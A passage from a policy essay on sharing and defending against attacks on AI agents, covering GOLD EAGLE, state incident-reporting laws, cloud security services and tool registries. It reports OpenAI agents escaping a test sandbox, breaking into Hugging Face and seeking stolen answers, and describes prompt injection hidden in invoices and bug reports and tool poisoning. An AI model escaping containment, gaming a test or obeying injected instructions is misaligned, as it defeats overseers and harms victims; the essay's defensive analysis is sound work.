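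For attacks on agents, there is a good case for admitting both infrastructure operators and model developers. An AI-ISAC made up only of operators would have their harness logs but nothing from the developers, while one made up only of developers would largely repeat the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. With a mixed membership, however, developers would have to describe weaknesses in their products in front of their customers, which they may not want to do. The dispute might also end if the government made AI a critical infrastructure sector in its own right, since developers would then fall within the Action Plan's wording on any reading. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a report that urges this change, with CISA responsible for protecting models and data centres.

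Plans for the AI-ISAC were still unsettled when Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, discussed it with reporters on February 3, 2026. He said a "pre-decisional memo" was still moving through government and that he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials were still weighing how far government or industry should lead. Andersen wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already did, or designing the center so poorly that industry would later build a parallel one. Six months later, the Open Secure AI Alliance published its draft of SAFE, which looks a lot like the parallel group he wanted to avoid.

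### GOLD EAGLE

The administration moved much faster on ordinary software flaws, which AI models had begun to find faster than people could fix them. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators that chose to take part. The clearinghouse, named GOLD EAGLE, opened on July 14, and the White House (2026) announced that it was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities.

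A report of a software flaw goes through roughly these steps:

1. GOLD EAGLE's software takes in the report, checks whether the flaw is real and merges duplicates.
2. If the report qualifies for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE, an existing online platform. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker privately, so that a repair can be ready before the details become public.
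3. Analysts at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has done this work since 1988, help the maker and other affected vendors to respond.
4. GOLD EAGLE passes repairs and advice to government agencies and infrastructure operators, with the most urgent first.

This order follows CISA's August account, as reported in ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. The National Law Review (2026) likewise describes GOLD EAGLE as a separate platform that routes selected reports into VINCE. Cybersecurity Dive instead describes VINCE as the point of entry, so even specialists have had trouble working out where to send a report. CISA also planned to replace VINCE for its own cases. According to CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*, the successor would launch on September 17, and CISA would accept reports only there after November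 17, 2026.

Software does much of the checking and ranking, but an official quoted by Gold in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* said that a team of engineers from industry and government would triage the flaws and fix them. The clearinghouse also tries to stop several organisations from scanning the same code for the same flaws. CISA and CERT/CC already share a ranking method that uses no numerical scores. Analysts answer questions such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw and whether they could automate the attack, and the answers lead to a decision about how quickly to act. But the National Law Review, writing soon after the launch, found no published guidance on how GOLD EAGLE itself would set priorities or what confidentiality it would give companies that report.

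Treasury houses the clearinghouse, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that, at the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day. The White House also did not name the participating companies. Its announcement mentioned open-source software partners, while Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that the national cyber director included developers of open-source AI models. These are different groups, and only the model developers could say much about how a model behaves.

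One reason for Treasury's role is that large banks were among the first users of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that this work depends on trust, which researchers and software makers have spent decades building with CERT/CC and CISA but not with Treasury. CERT/CC's involvement may help because it belongs to a federally funded research centre. Such centres must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies, so a company can share a secret with less fear that a rival will profit from it.

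Moussouris also doubted that CERT/CC had enough analysts, and without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. A database of unrepaired flaws is also an obvious target for spies and criminals, who could break into one system instead of a thousand. She still thought the clearinghouse could be valuable if the government ran it well. Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, an AI coding security firm, thought the private sector was already doing the job and that the government should restaff CISA instead. There was more support for GOLD EAGLE as a way of telling people which repairs matter and what to do about them, which seems right to me.

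 The government often knows which flaws attackers are after, and a small utility has few other ways to find out.

### Why a clearinghouse for flaws misses agent behaviour

The executive order limits the clearinghouse to software vulnerabilities and their patches. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, adds that a company with an active incident should keep using the existing channels for reporting incidents. So the shipping company could not report the invoice attack to GOLD EAGLE unless the attack also exposed a flaw in somebody's code.

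Widening the order would not be enough, because each step of the process is designed for defects in programs. An analyst can usually validate a software flaw by reproducing it. An instruction hidden in an invoice may fool an agent on one run and fail on the next, or work only with a particular system prompt, so a failed attempt to reproduce the attack is only weak evidence against the report. Duplicates are also harder to spot, because reports of the same software flaw point to the same code, while the same technique may fool two agents with different wording and through different tools. There may also be no single maker to send the report to, since the right repair could be narrower permissions at the shipping company, a filter in the harness or further training of the model, and a different organisation might be responsible for each.

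In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. GOLD EAGLE could help get that flaw repaired wherever the same software runs, but it has no process for studying why the agents looked for a way out, or for warning other companies that their own agents might do the same.

### Compelling companies to report

GOLD EAGLE and the planned AI-ISAC would receive only what companies choose to send, and the companies' recent conduct gives some reason to doubt that they would send their worst failures. After the Hugging Face case, OpenAI and other AI companies disclosed more breakouts by their agents. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that the companies often disclosed these breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had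 discovered them.

Voluntary reporting is also unfair to candid companies. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that says little. Requiring every company to report would remove this disadvantage.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all place a duty on frontier developers, roughly the companies that train the largest models. The three laws define the event to be reported, a "critical safety incident", identically. Any of the following counts:

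- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where catastrophic means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

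California gives a developer 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. A New York law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 sets a 72-hour limit and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

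The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, to report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The code of practice that companies can sign to show compliance sets deadlines for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day category matters most for agents because it can cover a breach even if nobody is hurt.

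All these duties fall on model developers, so the shipping company, the invoice provider, the registry and a cloud platform that only hosts somebody else's model would not have to report anything. A separate federal law from 2022 will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, once CISA has finished the regulation implementing it. This would cover some deployers, such as a bank whose agent an attacker had turned against it. In February 2026, Andersen hoped to announce something about the regulation within weeks.

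### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

Arnold and Llerena apply the state definition to the Hugging Face break-in and conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the three triggers that require harm. That leaves the deception trigger, which applies only if all of its conditions are met at once.

Arnold and Llerena first ask whether the models used deception against OpenAI. The agents got around restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which sounds deceptive. But they may have just used every means available to solve the task, and the public accounts in July did not establish whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Arnold and Llerena then ask whether this happened outside a test designed to produce the behaviour, and they think it arguably did. OpenAI was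 testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks in a closed environment, and as far as they know it had not planned for an attack on a real company.

The hardest requirement to satisfy is the increase in catastrophic risk. A model that can break into a company unaided is more dangerous than one that can't, but most improvements in capability make a model more dangerous in some way. Arnold and Llerena consider an incident with no injuries and limited financial loss far less serious than the mass casualties the laws are meant to address.

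Their main objection is that a company often can't tell whether an event meets the definition until someone has investigated it. An incident report is supposed to help people find out whether a model was deceptive or whether an event points to a larger danger. The SAFE draft avoids this problem by making unauthorised access reportable whatever the intent, so the break-in would clearly qualify. Oddly, this voluntary draft written by companies has a wider trigger than three state laws, although the companies can withdraw from it.

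A report under the state laws would also contain very little. They require not much more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders would need in order to learn from the break-in, including:

- how secure the test environment was
- what prompts and incentives the models had
- how the models' safeguards differed from those of public versions
- how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, stop it and alert those affected
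- whether similar events had happened before

They would base reporting on how much the government or the public would learn from an event. Surprising behaviour, signs of advanced ability in cyberattacks or biology, and security failures would all count, whether or not they caused harm. They also want the law to cover models that companies use only internally, since these are often more capable than the public versions and may run with fewer safeguards. Agencies would need the power to refine the rules as they learn, and to investigate when a summary is not enough. The list is persuasive, but it is hard to define which events we would learn most from. A company's lawyers would want a definition closer to SAFE's wording, and an agency would probably have to write it.

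### How fast a report should come

Alejandro Ortega's 2025 proposal for an AI incident regime would set a much shorter deadline than most of these laws. He compares frontier AI to nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, and borrows from the American rules for reporting incidents in those fields. A developer would prepare a "national security case" before releasing a model, and would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of an incident. The agency would then take part in changing the developer's safety and security procedures, whereas the state laws mostly leave repairs to the company.

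Arnold and Llerena see less need for speed. They think a few severe incidents need a rapid response, but many others, including the Hugging Face break-in, could allow more time so that engineers can deal with the problem before writing it up. Where an early warning is useful, a company could send a brief notice immediately and the details later.

The two positions are close in practice, because nobody can establish the cause of a complicated incident in a day, so a 24-hour report would be a bare notice. That notice could help if an attack is still under way, since an agency that could match it with a victim's complaint might save days. If the agency only files the notice, it might as well wait for the full report. Ortega's regime also covers models only after release, so it would need to be extended to cover an unreleased model, like one of the two that OpenAI was testing.

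### What happens to a report afterwards

A duty to report incidents to a regulator does not by itself help other defenders. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027 it must also publish an annual summary without names, but that would come too late for a company that receives the same poisoned invoice a week after the first victim.

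Arnold and Llerena also worry that if reports stay with a state agency that has little authority, society bears the burden of reporting but gets few of the benefits. They note that some state laws even restrict what an agency may share from companies' assessments of their own internal use of AI. They want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies directly and exchange selected information with allies. The EU's AI Act already allows the Commission and member states to make confidentiality agreements with other countries for such exchanges.

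A duty to report can also make companies more guarded, as the Frontier Model Forum argues. Arnold and Llerena warn that if companies have to report only what their risk assessments find, and no rule sets a minimum standard for those assessments, companies benefit from looking less hard. They propose setting a minimum standard and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports so that nobody suffers for having found a problem.

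That remedy should work better for assessments than for incidents. A company can't easily anonymise a break-in at a named victim, and the executive order that created GOLD EAGLE also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to access computers illegally. A developer whose agent gets into someone else's network without the developer intending it may well have committed no crime, because the main American hacking law requires intent. But its lawyers will still review the report carefully before it goes out, and they are likely to remove details.

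How much a duty to report reduces candour probably depends on what it covers. When an agent breaks into another company, the victim has its own evidence and the story may come out anyway, so the developer loses little by reporting early. After a near miss, only the developer has evidence, and it can decide not to look for more. This suggests requiring reports of unauthorised access and leaving most near misses to a voluntary channel with legal protection. California's reporting duty has applied only since January 2026, too recently to show how companies will respond.

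The federal government may be moving towards such a mixture. On November 12, 2026, President Trump's AI task force discussed progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA. It also discussed how infrastructure operators could describe attacks without fear of legal consequences. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which now provides part of that protection, is due to expire in December. CISA, which has the closest ties to infrastructure operators, has been absent from the public discussion of the task force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, reports experts' concern that the task force could struggle to work with operators without the agency.

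## The case for protection supplied by cloud platforms

An exchange or clearinghouse can help only after somebody has noticed an attack and reported it. Whoever receives the warning then needs staff who can change their own systems in response. The shipping company may have nobody for either job. But its cloud platform already runs the servers, checks the logins and employs security engineers, so it could look for and block attacks on every customer's agents, including those of customers that would never join an exchange.

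A large platform also sees more attacks than any single deployer. AWS's threat detection network takes in about 200 billion events a minute, according to Clubic's *AWS lâche les IA Mythos et GPT-6 Cyber sur les agents fantômes*. If criminals break into one customer's account from a particular address, AWS can search for that address in other accounts and block it there, without the victim having to describe the break-in to its competitors. AWS also says attackers now exploit flaws within minutes of their discovery, down from hours a few months ago. AWS sells security services, so it has a reason to exaggerate the threat, but if its claim is roughly right, an exchange that gives members four business days to file a report will often be too late to stop an attack from spreading.

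Many customers would welcome protection from their cloud provider. TechTarget's *Security highlights from AWS re:Invent 2025* (2025) describes a survey by the research firm Omdia in which 73% of organisations preferred security tools from their cloud provider and 92% thought providers should help secure what customers run. Providers have no general duty to do so. The survey measured what customers want and didn't test whether the tools work.

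### Scanning for a known flaw

Vulnerability scanning compares the software a customer runs with lists of known flaws, and a platform can automate nearly all of it. For example, a scan could flag versions of Langflow, an open-source program for building agents, earlier than 1.3.0. Those versions have a flaw, CVE-2025-3248, that lets anyone who can reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. In May 2025 CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.

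Suppose that staff at the shipping company have installed an old version of Langflow on two machines. One is a public server that can read the customer list, and the other is a test machine with no outside connection. A scan would go roughly as follows, and AWS offers versions of most of these steps, spread over several products:

1. The scanner makes an inventory of the company's agents and their components. AWS's Continuum service does this by reading code, finding the virtual machines that agents run on and identifying their data sources, as Clubic reports. It should find both copies of Langflow even if the staff told nobody about them.
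2. It compares the version of each component with public records of vulnerable versions. Both copies are older than 1.3.0, so both match.
3. It checks exposure and permissions. Security Hub, where AWS collects security alerts, links each AI system to its network connections, access rights and data stores, according to Help Net Security's *AWS retools Security Hub for AI and multicloud threats* (2026). Here the check shows that strangers can reach the public server and that the server can read the customer list.
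4. It ranks the results. Help Net Security's *AWS Continuum brings AI models to code vulnerability management* (2026) lists the questions that Continuum considers, including whether the component is deployed, whether anyone can reach it, and how much an attack would hurt the business. The public server goes to the top of the list.
5. It tests the finding. Continuum builds a working attack in a sandbox, an environment isolated from real systems, to weed out false alarms.
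6. It notifies the customer or makes the repair. The company could update Langflow, or cut off public access until somebody has time to update it. A person reviews Continuum's recommendations at first, and the customer can later let it make some repairs by itself.
7. It scans again, to confirm that the repair worked and that nobody has since installed another old copy.

When somebody publishes a new flaw, the platform can repeat the comparison for every inventory it holds, even if the shipping company hasn't read the advisory or suffered an attack. CISA's catalogue helps with the ranking because it is short. In March 2026 it contained 1,551 vulnerabilities, while the US government's main vulnerability database contained 339,010, according to *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026), a brief from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

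A platform's own software needs scanning too. AWS publishes a toolkit for building agents on AgentCore, its service for running them. Adversa AI's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Security Risks*, a security vendor's assessment, describes a flaw that allowed outsiders to inject code while an agent was being built. AWS fixed it in version 0.1.13 of the toolkit, and a scanner can find older versions the same way it finds an outdated copy of Langflow.

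### Attacks with no version to match

This process would do almost nothing to stop the hidden line in the invoice. An inventory would list the accounts agent, but the scanner would have no vulnerable version to look for, because the software is working as its developers intended. Updating the software might make no difference. EchoLeak's CVE identifier wouldn't help the scanner either, because it covers only Microsoft's product.

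Checking permissions would still be useful. Adversa AI warns about agents that process untrusted content, read private data and communicate with the outside world in the same session. The accounts agent does all three. The platform could point this out before any attack, and the company could stop the agent from emailing unfamiliar addresses. A second scan would show that the permission had changed, but not whether the model would refuse the next hidden instruction.

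OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on its user's computer, has both kinds of problem. Researchers at IBM reviewed its code as of February 2026 for *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026), which mentions CVE-2026-25253, a flaw that let an attacker run code after a single click by the user. A scanner can identify a flaw like that by checking which version is installed. But OpenClaw also typically runs with all of its user's privileges, and its main session runs outside any sandbox by default. An injected instruction could in theory make it rewrite its own settings and turn off its protections. The paper attributes this risk to letting an agent act as its user, so an update that left OpenClaw with the same powers wouldn't remove it.

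### What AWS, Microsoft and Google offer

AWS, the largest cloud provider, released a series of security services for agents in 2026. The main ones as of early December are listed below. Infobae's *Amazon amplía su alianza con OpenAI y anuncia nuevas herramientas de seguridad* (2026) confirms that the December releases are previews, and Clubic adds that customers have to sign up for the new Continuum functions.

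| AWS service | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Security Hub AI inventory | Lists models and agents, and links them to access rights and alerts | Released July 2026 |
| Continuum for agents | Finds undeclared agents on AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud | Preview |
| Continuum for code vulnerabilities | Finds, tests and repairs flaws in code | Full release October 2026 |
| GuardDuty AI Protection | Raises alerts about suspicious use of models | Released July 2026 |
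| Continuum for threats | Investigates attacks in progress, isolates machines and quarantines credentials | Preview |
| Guardrails in AgentCore | Checks agents' actions and tool calls for prompt injection and sensitive data | Announced June 2026 |
| Greenlight | Checks each action against rules the customer has written | Preview |

GuardDuty has the most detailed documentation. According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection* and *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types*, the service learns what is normal for each identity and account, such as which models it calls, from which network address, with which software and with how much text, and raises an alert when activity departs sharply from that pattern. This suits detecting stolen credentials, because a thief will often call models from a new address or run up an unusual bill. It would probably miss the invoice attack, because the clerk's agent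 would call its usual model from its usual address, and one extra line in an invoice would barely change the amount of text.

GuardDuty also reports direct prompt injection, in which the attacker puts hostile instructions straight into the prompt. It does so only if the customer has set up Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's filter for model inputs and outputs, and the filter identifies the attack with high confidence. AWS doesn't list instructions hidden in a document among the threats this alert covers. A customer who runs the accounts agent on AgentCore would have a better chance of catching them, since the filter can check the results of every authorised action and the input to every tool call made through AgentCore's gateway, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). Developers can also run the prompt injection check on its own, through the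 interface described in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026).

With Greenlight, the customer writes a rule in ordinary language, such as "never send customer records to an address outside the company", and the service translates it into a form that software can enforce. A separate environment then checks every action the agent tries to take. If the translation is right, the rule would stop the outgoing mail even if Greenlight didn't recognise the attacker's hidden line in the invoice. It wouldn't stop an attack that the customer hadn't thought of, such as one that made the agent approve a false invoice.

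These services rely less on AWS's view across its customers than the general argument suggests. GuardDuty builds each baseline from the history of a single identity or account, so an attack on one customer doesn't change what counts as unusual for another. Information from other customers is more likely to arrive through the threat intelligence that GuardDuty uses when it investigates an alert, or through Continuum's blocklist of malicious packages, agent skills and MCP servers. Amazon also reports malicious packages to a public database run by the Open Source Security Foundation, so companies that don't use AWS can benefit too. By December, Amazon had contributed more than 195,000 reports, over 80% of the total.

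IDC analyst Katie Norton said in TechTarget's *AWS AI Agents hone DevSecOps chops amid GitHub troubles* (June 2026) that Google Cloud, Microsoft's GitHub and several smaller firms had also introduced similar features for finding a flaw, validating it, fixing it and verifying the fix. She thought adoption of the versions run by AI agents was still at an early stage.

Google provides the clearest example of warnings drawn from attacks on other organisations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines evidence from break-ins investigated by Google's Mandiant unit, from its Gemini models and from the group's own research. In one case from the September edition, summarised in The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, an intruder used a leaked access token to start AI services and powerful computers in the victim's cloud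 account, then tried to obtain more. Other customers can learn from this to guard their tokens and set spending limits. Editions appeared in February, May, September and November 2026, so they can teach defenders about techniques but can't warn customers about charges they will face within days.

AWS and OpenAI have also begun to exchange findings about individual customers. When a programmer uses OpenAI's Codex, OpenAI's Daybreak service can analyse the code and report any flaws to Continuum. AWS then adds what it knows about the customer's systems and tells Daybreak what to fix. For now the exchange concerns flaws in the customer's code, and neither company has to tell the other about attacks.

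### How well the services work

AWS reports that Continuum's code scanner succeeded on 89% of the tasks in CyberGym-E2E, a test in which a system must find a flaw in a real software project, prove it with a working attack and repair it without breaking the project's own tests. AWS puts this 23% above the previous public record. It also says that its automated penetration tests take one or two days instead of two to six weeks (Help Net Security, *Amazon sends AI agents into pen testing and DevOps*, 2026).

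Both figures come from the seller and concern flaws in software. Neither measures what share of attacks on agents the services catch or how many false alarms they raise, which a deployer worried about the invoice attack would want to know.

Outside testing has been limited. An engineer at the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod switched on GuardDuty's AI protection in Tokyo the day after its release. *Amazon GuardDutyの新機能「AI Protection」を有効化してAIワークロードの脅威検知を試してみた* (2026) confirms that the service set up its own log channel and that Guardrails blocked a prompt attack. The test is a useful check that the product does what the manual describes, but it can't give a detection rate because it relied on sample alerts and a staged attack.

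False alarms could be a serious problem because attacks are rare. GuardDuty gives all three of its AI alerts a default severity of "Low", so a busy team may look at them last. AWS is testing an agent that investigates GuardDuty's alerts automatically. The July preview limited each account to ten investigations a day and 100 in total, according to Help Net Security's *AWS wants GuardDuty to automate the first steps of threat investigations* (2026). The customer in the earlier example, with 1,000 false alerts, could use the agent to check only a tenth of them.

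### What two penetration tests found

In a penetration test, security staff attack a system, with its owner's permission, to see how far they can get. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues ran two such tests on proprietary agent products to find out whether commercial agents, with their stricter reviews, were safer than open-source ones. They don't name the products, and their team tests both IBM's own systems and those of other organisations, so the tests may not have been fully independent.

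One product was an assistant that read bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss code, and suggested repairs. The testers had its source code and a copy running in an isolated cloud environment. They considered two kinds of attacker: one who could only read the code and file bug reports, and one who could also change the code. The attack that worked needed only the first kind of access. The testers hid instructions in a bug report so that people viewing the page wouldn't see them, and the assistant followed the instructions. The testers were then able to run their own code on the machine that hosted the assistant. From there they reached cloud storage holding copies of subscribed projects' code, so a bug report on one project could have exposed the code of others.

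The other product let customers build and publish their own agents. The testers acted as a customer and looked for ways to get from an agent into the platform itself. They left aside the obvious possibility that a customer might build a malicious agent on purpose. Customers could run any Python code, and the testers used this to gain control of the container, the supposedly separate space where the code ran. The container had no limits on outgoing connections and held certificates and details of internal services. Some data also remained from earlier runs, so one customer might have been able to read another's files.

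The cloud platform's monitoring did not flag the attack because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address. The GitHub assistant's team had assumed that the infrastructure was safe enough, since it already hosted ordinary applications and was monitored for unusual behaviour. The team also argued that when users asked for a review, "they are consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent", but the users couldn't see the hidden instructions.

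This casts doubt on the idea that a platform will notice attacks on its customers' agents. It doesn't show that AWS's newer services would fail, because the tests covered only two products and predated most of those services. Some of the new services address the same weakness. For example, AWS IAM for Agents, announced in December, gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). Logs could then separate an agent's actions from those of the surrounding service. Repeating the IBM tests with the new protections on would be far more informative than another benchmark of code repair.

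The findings also support part of the case for platforms. Eykholt and colleagues recommend isolating the code that agents run, restricting outgoing connections, limiting each agent to what its current task requires, filtering inputs and outputs, and logging the agent's internal steps. They doubt that ordinary developers have the expertise for all this, and want ready-made sandboxes that developers can add with a simple call. Cloud platforms are well placed to supply them. Isolation seems to matter a great deal, since *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites an evaluation in which more than 75% of hostile commands succeeded against agents without it.

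### What customers still have to do

Cloud contracts usually follow a shared responsibility model, in which the provider secures the cloud and the customer secures what it puts there. For an agent, the customer's share is large. The shipping company has to switch on GuardDuty's AI protection, set up the prompt attack filter, choose whether the filter should block attacks or only report them, and decide what each agent may open. In its guidance for agents, AWS also asks customers to check inputs in their own applications and to test the agent with both harmful and legitimate prompts. A company too small to join an exchange may struggle to do all of this.

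Cost could be another obstacle. AWS charges for GuardDuty's AI protection by the volume of log data it analyses, so the price rises with the number of model calls. OpenAI has set aside $25 million in AWS credits for customers in essential services to try its security models on their own software. At $50,000 for each eligible customer, that would cover 500 organisations. Small deployers would probably gain more if platforms switched on basic filters and sandboxes by default and let experts turn them off.

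If the agent is part of a vendor's product, AWS's alerts go to the vendor, and the shipping company depends on the vendor to pass them on. Most organisations also use more than one cloud; only 8% of those in Omdia's survey had a single provider. Security Hub can now check virtual machines and identities on Microsoft Azure, and Continuum can list agents there and on Google Cloud. But GuardDuty's AI protection analyses records from AWS's own AI services, so a company could have a complete list of its agents and receive alerts about only some.

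### What platforms cannot see

Even when a platform keeps logs, they may lack the detail needed to tell an attack from a fault. A rule written by the security company Elastic and republished on Detection.FYI looks for bursts of failed tool calls on AgentCore, which could mean that an attacker is probing a tool for weaknesses. But the logs identify only the gateway that handles the calls, not the tool or the caller. A tool that is broken for everybody therefore produces the same pattern as one customer attacking it, and an analyst has to rule out a fault first.

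Reading the calls would often settle the matter, but under terms like Bedrock's the platform may not have kept their contents or may not be allowed to read them. GuardDuty's alerts about unusual activity rely instead on details such as the network address and the amount of text. This protects the customer's privacy but means these alerts can't reveal a hidden instruction.

Some customers want to hide more than their prompts. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data from the cloud operator while a program is using it. The processor keeps the agent's code and data in an area of memory that the operator's software can't read. It then produces a signed report on the code running there, so the customer can check that it is the right code before sending any secrets. A bank might want this protection in case criminals take over the cloud platform or a dishonest employee there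 looks at the bank's records.

A platform that can't read an agent's memory can't check it for signs of an attack. The operator can still see that a machine is running and sending traffic, but not the invoice or the request to open the customer list.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a partial solution that treats the cloud operator as a possible attacker. Omega runs several agents inside one protected virtual machine, checks their tool calls against the user's policy and records each action in a log that reveals any tampering. It blocked a range of attacks in the researchers' own tests. After an incident, the customer could give the log to the platform or to an exchange, which could verify that nobody had altered it. Such a log is better evidence than today's cloud logs. But the customer would have to notice the attack, or at least be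 willing to hand over the log, so the platform could no longer protect customers who do nothing.

The conflict is still fairly small. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 technology leaders in which 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting or testing it. They found no widely established framework that protects an agent from end to end. For example, ordinary confidential virtual machines protect the main processor's memory but not the graphics processors that usually run the model, which need their own protected hardware. As the technology improves, platforms and customers will have to agree on which warnings can leave the protected area.

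### Flaws in the cloud itself

A deployer that relies on its platform for protection also has to trust the platform's own software, often with little information about it. According to the Atlantic Council, cloud providers don't comprehensively disclose flaws that they can fix without customer action. Microsoft and Google announced in 2024 that they would issue CVE identifiers for critical flaws in their cloud services, but each company decides how severe a flaw is. A flaw without an identifier can't appear in CISA's catalogue, so the government loses one of its main ways of warning people that attackers are exploiting it.

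Providers could reply that customers don't need to know about a flaw they can't repair. Publishing every minor defect would also add to an already overloaded system. But a customer might need to check whether anyone read its data before the repair, or whether the logs it relies on were accurate at the time. Other providers might have the same flaw. The Atlantic Council cites research showing that clouds built by different companies can share weaknesses because they use the same open-source components or similar designs.

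In July 2025 researchers at the security firm Wiz found a flaw in an Nvidia toolkit that cloud providers use to run AI software in containers. The flaw could let a program escape from its container, whichever provider's cloud it ran on. It received a CVE identifier, so everyone could look for it. When a researcher finds a similar weakness in one provider's private code, nobody has a systematic process for checking whether other providers have it too. Providers pay outsiders to report flaws, and Google's cloud programme had paid about $3.6 million over the previous year, but each programme is separate and no provider has to publish what it learns. Volunteers have built a public database of cloud flaws, but they can't make providers contribute.

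The level of protection also depends on the provider. The Atlantic Council warns that newer cloud companies specialising in AI may lack the mature security teams of the largest platforms. A deployer that chooses a newer company because it has processors available may get much less help than an AWS customer.

Moving to a large platform brings a different risk, because one failure can affect many organisations at once. DFRLab's *Critical Infrastructure and the Cloud* (2023) describes the Sunburst attacks, in which intruders compromised Microsoft's cloud identity services as one route into several US government agencies. A platform that can quarantine credentials and isolate machines for thousands of customers would be an even more attractive target. A false alarm in an automatic defence might also shut down a healthy business. Customers can reduce this danger by requiring human approval, but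 this slows the defence.

A few companies would also control most of the evidence. Amazon already supplies the great majority of reports in the public database of malicious packages, so the database would suffer badly if Amazon stopped. AWS can choose which attacks to publicise and which to use only in its own products, and knowledge of attacks helps it sell those products. Amazon has also invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it might hesitate to publish evidence that embarrassed either company.

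In a brief, the Atlantic Council calls for the White House's cyber office to lead a government-backed system for sharing data on cloud flaws, common configuration mistakes and attackers' techniques. The system would prioritize weaknesses found on several large platforms. GOLD EAGLE, which opened four months after the brief, coordinates software repairs but doesn't require cloud providers to disclose their own flaws. The Council also asks Congress to restore the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated a 2023 break-in at Microsoft before the government dissolved the board in early 2025. The new board would have the power to demand evidence, so a cloud company could no longer decide by itself how much investigators saw.

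## The case for screening and recall by tool registries

A cloud platform protects only its own customers, but a malicious tool can reach agents on any cloud or on a laptop. Many of these agents get their tools from the same few registries. If a registry catches a malicious tool before publishing it, nobody can install it from there, and no victim has to notice an attack and report it. The registry's check also saves each deployer from having to do the same work.

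The check can also be cheap. Many registries offer skills, which are folders of instructions that tell an agent how to do a task, sometimes with programs to run. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) paid about one cent per skill to have a language model compare the skill with the software project around it. At that price, checking the nearly 80,000 skills they found on Skills.sh, a large marketplace, would cost about $770.

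### From submission to recall

Suppose a developer submits the invoice tool that the shipping company's agent uses. A registry that did the whole job would take these steps:

1. Verify the publisher, as the official MCP Registry does.
2. Scan the code for malware and exposed passwords. Scan the tool's description too, because the agent's model reads it and may obey instructions hidden there, an attack known as tool poisoning.
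3. Record the version number and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the files. Changing one character changes the hash, so a deployer can pin the tool, which means accepting only the version that the registry checked.
4. Scan each new version and compare it with the previous one.
5. Remove the tool if it turns out to be malicious.
6. Tell everyone who has installed it.

### One added line in an email tool

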